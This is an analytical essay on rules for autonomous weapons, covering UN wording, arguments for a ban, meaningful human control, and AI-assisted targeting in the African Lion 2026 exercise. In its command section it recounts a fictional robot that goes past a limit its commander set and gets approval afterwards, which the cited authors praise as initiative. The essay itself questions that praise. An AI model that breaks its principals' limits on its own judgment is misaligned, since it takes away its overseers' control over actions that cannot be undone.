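A UN group of government experts has been trying to agree on international rules for autonomous weapons. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that the group has replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines the American preference for "judgment" with other countries' preference for "control". It also leaves room for disagreement, because a government can argue that its context calls for very little of either.

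Some governments still prefer the older term, meaningful human control, which 42 states backed in a joint statement to the group in September 2025, according to The Cove. British policy uses both ideas, calling for meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". The group was due to report by the end of 2026, but its wording will not be binding unless governments put it into an agreement.

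### A ban on weapons that choose their own targets

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody should be killed unless a person has considered that particular attack. Someone who set limits hours earlier cannot take account of a soldier who has just dropped his rifle to surrender. A ban would also be clearer than rules that use words such as "appropriate", which officials can interpret so loosely that a person sitting at a screen is enough.

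The main objection to a complete ban is that some automatic weapons save lives. It would rule out Patriot's automatic mode, even against a ballistic missile heading for a city. Governments could make an exception for missile defence, but a ban with that exception wouldn't have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot misidentified both aircraft as missiles and attacked them. An exception would therefore need its own safeguards, such as limits on where and when crews may use the automatic mode.

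A ban would also be difficult to verify. Patriot crews can change modes with a switch, and an executive at ULTRA's manufacturer told CBS News that the company could technically automate the vehicle's machine gun. An inspector who saw either weapon in a depot could not tell how soldiers would use it in battle. This weakens the case for relying on inspections but not the moral case for a ban, since governments forbid other conduct in war that they can often prove only afterwards.

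### Meaningful human control

Supporters of meaningful human control focus on whether a person can make an informed decision, wherever they stand in the attack. Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier reviews to identify four common requirements:

- The operator has enough training and clear information to make informed decisions.
- The operator can intervene effectively and has time to do so.
- Designers have tested the weapon thoroughly, and it behaves predictably.
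- People are accountable for the weapon from its design to its retirement.

The Patriot cases show why this standard is useful. The crew that shot down the Tornado had poor information and little training in spotting false alarms, and the officer in the F/A-18 case did not understand what his order would do. An official could still claim "positive human control" because a crew was present, but a serious test against the first two requirements could have revealed these problems before the war.

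Hepworth and colleagues object that close supervision removes much of the benefit of autonomy. Supervision can slow a weapon down, and it gives an enemy a radio link to attack. They see a contradiction in building an autonomous weapon and then preventing it from acting autonomously.

This is a strong objection to constant supervision but a weaker one to meaningful human control as a whole. A commander could limit an attack to a small area for ten minutes and accept that nobody could intervene during that time. Some supporters would count this as meaningful control if the commander knew who was in the area and how the weapon would behave. Others would disagree, because the commander could not respond if someone surrendered during the attack.

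### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose that people command robots rather than control them. Western armies already use "mission command", in which a commander gives subordinates a purpose and limits, then lets them decide how to carry out the mission. The commander's intent is a short statement of the purpose, the general method and the desired result. A robot would receive the commander's intent and limits much as a subordinate unit does.

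The philosopher Kate Devitt had already used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a somewhat different idea. She suggested setting out what a weapon may do in a range of situations, in instructions modelled on the directives that patients write about their future medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional robot that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers its commander three routes. The commander chooses the partly covered one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the robot to report with a recommendation if a detour will add more than 5% to the journey. When dust could reveal its position, the robot slows down by itself, since this adds only 2 to 3% to the journey.

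Then a fallen tree blocks the path, and the only suitable detour would add 7%. The robot tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because its purpose is to save the soldier, and the commander approves once the link returns. Hepworth and colleagues consider the robot's decision good initiative.

The story makes a persuasive case for giving an evacuation robot some discretion, because stopping beside the tree could have killed its passenger. But it is a poor test of authority over weapons. The robot exceeded a limit its commander had set, and he approved only afterwards. If an armed robot exceeded its limits by attacking a building, the commander's later judgment could not undo the harm to the people inside.

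A commander can apply the proposal to weapons more safely by separating preferences from prohibitions. A robot that loses its communications link might be allowed to choose its own route or speed, but never to add a new kind of target or leave its assigned area. The robot would sometimes miss an opportunity to attack, which is reasonable when the commander can't judge the new situation.

Treating a robot like a subordinate unit is also a problem because soldiers know their commander's habits, can recognise an unlawful order and can face trial for what they do. Hepworth and colleagues accept that trust between commander and robot goes only one way, but they judge that the robot can follow the other principles of mission command, some only within limits. They base this partly on a fictional story they wrote, in which the robot always understands its instructions, but the story cannot show how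 often a real robot would understand them.

### Responsibility when nobody can intervene

Hepworth and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons leave no gap in responsibility, because every attack follows from human decisions to design the weapon, approve it, deploy it and set its limits. They would hold the military unit accountable as a team instead of relying on one operator's ability to intervene.

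The Tornado inquiry shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility for such a chain. It named eight contributing factors, including the software's criteria, the rules for firing, crew training, the Tornado's faulty transponder and the planning of aircraft routes. Different people were responsible for different factors, and the crew followed their rules, so each could reasonably point to the others' part in the deaths.

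People can be responsible for harm that nobody could stop at the time, if they had the knowledge and power to prevent it earlier. Whoever approved the software's criteria could have narrowed them to the missiles Iraq had. Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years before. To hold such people accountable, an army would need to record who approved the criteria, the testing and the limits for each mission, and what they knew at the time.

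It would be fair to blame a commander who sent a robot into a crowded district with limits meant for an empty one. If the cause was a software defect that testers had missed, blaming the commander would be less fair, and the people who tested and approved the weapon should answer for it, even though they were far from the attack.

### Three minutes at African Lion

The military case against waiting for approval is strongest when many missiles arrive at once. If 12 missiles will arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception, she can approve only six, and the other six get through. Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation and warns that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed.

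Some commanders apply this argument to war in general. General Dagvin Anderson, who leads US Africa Command, told CBS News that he found the idea of AI taking over lethal decisions "ghoulish", but that it would be foolish not to adopt the technology because adversaries will. However, an enemy's speed matters only where a delay would let the target escape or do harm. A supply depot, for example, will usually still be there in half an hour, so a commander gains little by attacking it without checking.

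African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, showed how quickly people may now have to decide. Staff in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield, used Maven, a Palantir system that analyses battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. They could query it in ordinary language through Anthropic's model Claude. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said one decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered artillery to fire.

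Under the 2023 directive, artillery that fires on a person's order isn't an autonomous weapon, even if software found the target. CSIS argues that this misses an important change, and that software that gathers data and selects targets should also count as a weapon system. The argument is persuasive because the person giving the order may see only what the software displays.

Three minutes may be enough time for a person's review. Much of the earlier two or three hours may have gone on collecting data and passing messages, and removing that delay does not weaken the review. Leonguerrero did not say how much of the three minutes the approver had. If collecting the data took one minute and giving the order took 20 seconds, the approver would have 100 seconds, enough to look at a recent image and compare the location with lists of friendly units and protected sites. They would probably run out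 of time if they also had to phone a nearby unit to ask whether civilians had moved in.

Much of the review therefore has to happen beforehand. Staff can keep lists of protected sites up to date, agree which kinds of target always need a longer check, and give the approver a source of information that does not depend on Maven. Above all, the approver has to be free to take longer without justifying it. If commanders instead use the saved time to attack more targets, one person could face 20 decisions in an hour, with the same three minutes for each.

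CBS News reports how fast the decision was but not whether the exercise tested the approver's judgment. Organisers could test it by planting mistakes among the recommended targets, such as a friendly convoy or a clinic, and comparing how many the approvers reject when given three minutes and when given thirty. Speeding up the process has done little harm if approvers still reject nearly all the mistakes in three minutes. If they let most of them through, their approval protects no better than the Patriot crews' veto did.
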